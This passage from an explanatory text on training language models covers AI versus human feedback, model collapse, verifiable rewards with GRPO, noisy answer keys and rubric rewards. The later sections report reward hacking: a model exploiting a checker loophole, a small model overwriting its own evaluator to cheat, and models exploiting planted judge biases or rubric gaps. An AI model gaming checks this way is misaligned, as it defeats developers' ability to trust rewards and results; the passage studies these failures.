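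That last comparison isn't quite fair to the older assistants. Anthropic's earlier crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistants trained on their labels learned to be evasive. For the new evaluation, the researchers told crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the older assistants lost points partly for behavior they had been trained to show. The result shows that a few sentences can steer a model towards a new goal, but not that the model judges harm better than people with the same instructions would.

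### When comparisons add little

AI feedback became popular after 2023, when open models trained on it did well in tests. Usually, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 judged the comparisons. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that the models improved because GPT-4's judgements made up for GPT-3.5's weaker writing.

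They tested this by training several pretrained models on the same set of prompts in three ways:

- instruction tuning on GPT-3.5's answers
- instruction tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, followed by DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the rest
- instruction tuning on GPT-4's answers

GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Training on GPT-4's comparisons as well as GPT-3.5's answers usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But training on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every pretrained model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. The results were much the same with Claude in GPT-4's place.

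A simulation in the paper, using 100 possible answers ranked from worst to best, shows one possible reason. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Training the student on comparisons between its own answers improves it, but hardly any of those answers are as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher gives a higher average.

GPT-4 was also the judge in the final evaluation, and models tend to favour text like their own, which could have helped the models that imitated GPT-4's answers. The models trained on GPT-4's comparisons also had an advantage, because they had learned its preferences directly.

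Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback. Annotators may lack the time or knowledge to write a detailed answer but still prefer one when they see it, so a model can learn more from their comparisons than from their demonstrations. A strong model's answers, by contrast, are already close to the ones it prefers. It can also be cheaper for a model to write an answer than to compare two, because it has to read both to compare them.

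### Sending the difficult comparisons to people

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. This understates human bias, since people share a preference for long answers and a confident tone. Still, a single model labelling an entire dataset will repeat its errors throughout, and more labels from the same model won't reveal them. That makes it attractive to have a model label most comparisons and have people label only the ones it probably got wrong.

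Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find those comparisons. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels. For each pair, the researchers then calculate

$$\Delta = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_c$ is the answer GPT-4o chose and $y_r$ is the one it rejected. A large positive $\Delta$ means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels, so the researchers keep it. When $\Delta$ is strongly negative, the label contradicts that pattern and they reverse it automatically. People judge pairs with low values that are less extreme. A new reward model then trains on the reliable labels and several copies of each human one, and the process repeats.

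The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels for only 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, the reward model's agreement with human choices rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, 7% of the labels raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then trained language models with DPO on the resulting labels. The table gives the share of comparisons these models won against a model with instruction tuning only, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

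| Source of the preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels alone didn't help, and human labels helped much more when the researchers chose the pairs to be labeled. Xu and colleagues think the mixed labels beat the purely human ones because their method leaves out noisy examples. But human labels were still essential: after five rounds without any, agreement on HH-RLHF had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% in a similar run with human labels.

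The 89.6% is surprisingly high for a dataset with so many doubtful labels. Earlier reward models predicted HH-RLHF's choices only a little over 70% of the time, so the pairs in this experiment may have been cleaner or easier than usual. The saving in effort refers to the number of labels and not necessarily to money, because difficult pairs take longer to judge and annotators disagree on them most.

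The method can also miss consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake on most pairs of one kind, the reward model learns it as part of the pattern, and $\Delta$ is large and positive. The researchers therefore ask people to check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, less than 0.1% of the data. They found no serious disagreement in their experiments, but a sample that small could easily miss an error confined to one subject.

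### What model-written data leaves out

People's answers vary more in wording than models' do. Schaffelder and Gatt compared the human answers in the Dolly dataset with those of twelve models and scored how little the answers in each set overlapped in wording. The human answers scored 89.2 out of 100 and the models' 79.6, and larger models did no better than small ones. The models' longer answers may have increased the overlap, but the human vocabulary also grew much faster with the amount of text, so length can't account for the whole gap. Human and model answers differed little in how much they varied in meaning, probably because all the answers responded to the same questions.

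Training on these answers also makes a model's output more predictable. The researchers measured this by calculating the perplexity of text from the fine-tuned versions under the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. Perplexity was 2.68 for the version trained on human answers, 1.26 for the one trained on the original model's own answers, and 1.38 for the one trained on answers from four model families. Training on answers from several families made the model better at predicting human text, while training on Llama's answers alone made it worse.

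Using several sources therefore recovers some of the lost variety, but not nearly all of it. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of which models were used, because the single source and the student were always Llama models. Three unfamiliar models might have helped just because they weren't Llama. Higher perplexity isn't always good either, because badly written answers are also hard to predict.

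Human data has a clearer advantage in languages with less text online. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to classify texts in 11 languages by features such as topic or sentiment, using either human-labelled examples or examples that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had generated from ten human ones. With up to about 100 training examples, both kinds worked equally well. With 400, the models trained on human examples scored up to 5 percentage points higher in English and German, and up to 10 points higher in languages such as Welsh, Telugu and Swahili.

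The generated examples stopped helping because they were too alike. Pecher and colleagues did nothing to make them more varied, so a better method might narrow the gap. Classifying texts also differs from writing answers, so the gap could be larger or smaller in instruction tuning. The generated examples were still valuable in languages where annotators are hard to find. With as few as 50 of them, small models usually classified texts better than the large model that had written the examples.

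### How model collapse happens

If developers keep training models on the outputs of earlier models, the outputs can become less varied with each generation. Researchers call this decline model collapse, though they define the term in different ways. Rare outputs disappear first. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers uses an unusual but useful way of explaining fractions, and a developer trains the next model only on 1,000 answers sampled from that model. The chance that none of them uses this explanation is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the explanation is probably lost permanently.

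Common alternatives can disappear as well if the developer samples at a low temperature. Suppose a model explains fractions with pizza 60% of the time and with number lines 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, 69% of its answers use pizza. If each new model is trained on the previous model's answers, matches them exactly, and is sampled at the same temperature, the share rises to 84% and then to 96%. The low temperature that removed the chess models' scattered mistakes can also remove good answers that are less common.

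Lambert associates collapse mostly with training on a single model's unfiltered, repetitive outputs. Developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. In the fractions example, keeping the original human answers in every round would keep the number lines from vanishing. In his lecture, Lambert calls collapse an outdated worry.

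That seems right for the catastrophic version, since leading models are now trained on huge amounts of model-written data and have kept improving. But a milder loss is still possible. Schaffelder and Gatt found narrower output after a single round of fine-tuning, in models that otherwise worked normally. Standard tests usually measure whether an answer is good, so a developer who relies on them may not notice that the model now gives nearly the same good answer to everyone.

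Filters don't remove all the errors that a model inherits from its teacher. If a teacher model gets a fact wrong, all its students can learn the error, and a judge from the same model family may well approve it. Human annotators also share misconceptions, but a developer can hire people with different training. Using teachers from several companies has a similar effect only if those models have different weaknesses.

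### Where laboratories still pay for people

Lambert concluded in 2026 that model-written demonstrations had largely replaced human-written ones, but that it was less clear whether AI feedback could replace human preference comparisons. Academic studies often find AI feedback about as good as human feedback, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback later.

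Even when models write all the answers and make most of the comparisons, the pipeline depends on people at several points. People wrote the 175 tasks behind Self-Instruct and the principles behind Constitutional AI, and crowd workers wrote the harmful prompts on which Anthropic tried those principles. Real users' prompts still have an advantage over invented ones. A model judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but people still have to establish the right answers for the tests that check whether its scores are correct.

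It is less clear why the laboratories value human comparisons so much. The laboratories publish little about how they use these comparisons, and no study has compared human and AI feedback across all kinds of tasks to find where each works better. Human feedback might give finer control over a product's behaviour, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this. He also suggests in his lecture that the advantage may come less from the comparisons than from the prompts and the signals users give without being asked, which a laboratory with a popular chatbot has and its competitors can't buy.

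## Automatic checks and expert-written rubrics

When a question has a known answer or a coding task has tests, developers can train a model without a human or AI judge. A short program compares the model's answer with an answer key, or runs tests on the model's code, and returns a "verifiable reward" of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The Tülu 3 project introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), and DeepSeek's R1 made the method popular. RLVR needs no preference comparisons, but someone still has to write the answer key and the tests.

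### Scoring an answer against its group

Most RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

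Suppose the model writes eight answers to the problem about the $100 coat whose price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. Two answers are $99, which is correct, five are $100 and one is $110. With the correct answer key, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the key is wrong.

| Answer | Times given | Advantage, key $99 | Advantage, key $100 | Advantage, key $87 |
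|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 | 0 |
| $100 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 | 0 |
| $110 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 | 0 |

If the answer key is $100, training reinforces the model's most common mistake and suppresses the correct answer. If the key is $87, all eight answers fail, so the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most harm when the model tends to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

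A question that the model always answers correctly also gives advantages of zero. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept only problems that their model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. As models improve, people have to keep supplying harder problems with reliable answers.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

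Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that the answer key might hardly matter. They used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
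| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer labelled incorrect | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Random rewards should otherwise cancel out, since every answer is as likely to gain as to lose. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to about 0.012, or from 0.80 to 0.96. Clipping can therefore strengthen behaviors the model already has, even if the rewards contain no information.

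One such habit that helped this model was writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it wrote code in about 90% of answers or more. Making it begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by almost 22 points. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little from training with the wrong or random rewards, or got worse.

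The gains also shrank on new problems. On AIME 2025, which is more recent than the models' training data, training on correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500 and attributes it to the Qwen model having seen test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

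The starting score of 49.4% was probably too low as well. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what good prompting achieves without any training before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

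### Correct answers among the "incorrect" ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had labelled incorrect and used as answer keys, and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format.

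To clean the whole set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used software and a GPT-5 judge to look for matches. They removed 16.4% of the examples, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They found no mistakes by the judge in a final sample of 100.

A model trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, 10.0 points lower on AIME, and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With one attempt at each problem, it was slightly better on average than the untrained model, but with several attempts it was less likely to get at least one right.

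Smaller shares of wrong answers also lowered scores. Averaged over the tests, scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO on data with half the answers wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO on clean data.

These wrong answers came from the untrained Qwen model, so they resemble the $100 key in the coat example. The model matched them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the wrong key was working better.

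Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. They have strong evidence against the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as correct ones, but mislabelled answers can't explain the gains from random rewards, which used no labels. Their own test differed from random rewards because it used random numbers as the answer key. It left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Under a random key, almost every group of 16 answers gets no reward, but a single lucky match in a group gets an advantage of 3.87. Reinforcing such guesses might explain the drop in accuracy, though Zhu and Kang did not test this.

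### Errors in human-written database queries

The wrong answers in that experiment came from a model, so Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people. They used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with queries meant to answer them. A typical mistake in such data would be a query that counts orders when the question asks how many customers placed one.

The researchers drew 600 training examples at random. For each example, one researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and they repeated this until the example passed. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%.

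Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. On test questions that another group, Arcwise, had corrected, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. A variant of GRPO designed for noisy rewards did not consistently help, and models trained with it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples.

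This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that how carefully people prepare an answer key affects the trained model. It comes from one kind of task with an exceptionally high error rate, and the models were trained on the same 600 examples ten times. Errors would probably do much less harm in a large dataset with only a few per cent of them.

### Random errors and fixed ones

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses with a different kind of error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. With probability $p$, they swapped passes and failures in every test result for a whole group of answers.

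Without noise, the model's average test score was 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of that. It was 2 points lower at 30% and dropped sharply at 40% and above. Given the margins of error, the true losses could be larger, up to 2.9 points at 20%.

Reversing a group's rewards changes the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$. Random annotator mistakes shrink the more popular answer's lead by the same factor. When $p$ is 20%, 60% of the signal remains. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time a problem came up in training, so a problem that was wrongly rewarded on one pass was usually rewarded correctly on the next, whereas a wrong answer key gives the wrong reward every time.

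*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses when errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. The result depends on

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right answers it rejects. The model learns if $J$ is above 0 and gets worse if it is below. In the coat example with the $100 key, the checker rejects both right answers and accepts five of the six wrong ones, so $J$ is 1 − 0.83 − 1 = −0.83. A dataset can have a positive $J$ overall and still train the model to make mistakes on particular kinds of question.

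A model's tolerance for noise also depends on its earlier training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that once half the labels were wrong, Llama got worse at mathematics and Qwen got worse at graph puzzles that are rare in pretraining data. Llama's reward during training rose about as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests it was memorising the labels.

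After Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions with the reasoning written out, it could learn to generalize from noisy rewards. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. There are still few results from models other than Qwen. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

### Checks that reject good answers or accept bad ones

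Even with a correct answer key, an automatic checker can reject correct answers. Software that compares text might treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four common configurations of mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of a set of answers that were all equivalent to the key.

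Tests for programs more often err by accepting wrong answers. The program that gets leap years wrong would pass any number of tests with dates in 2023. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed all the tests. Adding tests can create the opposite problem. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the extra tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

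Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, measured how this trade-off affects training data. They had a model write programs and tests, kept the programs that passed, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised the fine-tuned model's score by about 3 points. Requiring three or four lowered it, because the stricter filter mostly removed harder problems. The study used tests to filter data for instruction tuning, but similar errors would occur if the tests supplied the reward in reinforcement learning.

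Better tests helped more than additional ones. When the researchers prompted the test-writing model to look for unusual inputs and untested parts of a program, the trained model gained another 3 points. Accepting programs that passed only 70% of the tests also improved the results with these better tests, but made them worse with the basic tests because it let in too many bad programs.

In reinforcement learning, a wrongly accepted answer is more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce more like it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can learn to exploit a checker's errors matters more than how often the checker is wrong. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the loophole worked only half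 the time, the model did not exploit it. In another experiment, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

A developer may not notice, since the reward keeps rising. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose separately auditing whether answers are correct, and in their experiments even partial audits reduced accepted errors. But the audits may have to be frequent, since Egashira and colleagues could prevent the worst collapses only by using a perfect checker at every second training step.

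### Turning expert judgement into a checklist

Most requests for medical advice, legal analysis or writing have no single correct answer to check a response against. In late 2024, developers began using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, to extend reinforcement learning to these tasks. A judge model checks which criteria a response meets, and the weights of those criteria determine the reward.

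For example, a parent might ask what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever. A doctor could write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −2 | No | Yes |

A simple way to calculate the reward is to add up the weights of the criteria that apply and divide by the total of the positive weights:

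$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k(y)$ is 1 if it applies to answer $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Answer A gets 6/9, or 0.67, and answer B gets 2/9, or 0.22. GRPO can then compare these rewards within a group as it compares passes and failures.

A preference comparison would show only that the doctor prefers A. The rubric also records why, and a developer can use it to grade any number of new answers without asking her again. Lambert says training with rubrics has improved models in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

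Each prompt usually needs its own rubric, so writing rubrics for a whole training set takes a lot of work, and developers often have a model write them. In a prompt for science questions that Lambert reproduces, the model has to write 7 to 20 criteria, label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and give it a weight. The model also receives a reference answer as guidance.

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without reference answers. The experiment shows that a rubric writer needs good information about the question, but it doesn't show whether experts write better criteria than models do. If most of the benefit comes from the reference answer, an expert's time might be more useful for writing or checking that answer than for drafting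 criteria.

### Meeting the criteria with a bad answer

An answer can meet every criterion and still be bad. In the fever example, an answer that does everything the doctor wanted but adds an invented dose of paracetamol gets the full reward of 1, because no criterion covers that error. If such answers sound more complete to the judge, training may make them common.

Lambert reproduces a rubric with a similar gap. It applies to a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. The five high-priority criteria cover the number of artefacts, their different cultures and periods, their significance, their mysterious origins and a sense of intrigue. None of the ten criteria requires the artefacts to be obscure, and only one, with lower priority, mentions accuracy. A model could therefore meet all the high-priority criteria with five invented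 artefacts. Several of the other criteria reward clear, engaging or consistent writing, which requires no knowledge of archaeology.

The judge can also be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. Gupta and Joshi checked a weak judge against a panel of leading models and found that it wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones. As training with the weak medical judge went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%.

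There was no such trend with a strong judge, but the rubric was still flawed. When other model judges compared answers without the rubric, they still chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges have biases, so the figure isn't a direct measure of quality, but it suggests that the trained model had learned to satisfy the rubric's criteria while getting worse at something the rubric left out.

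In one experiment, training with reversed rubric criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it more gradually. When researchers gave judges eight biases, models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two. An auditing model that inspected the training runs without being told about the biases flagged all six that were exploited. Planted biases may be easier to spot than a missing criterion, which an auditor can notice only by knowing what a good answer should contain.
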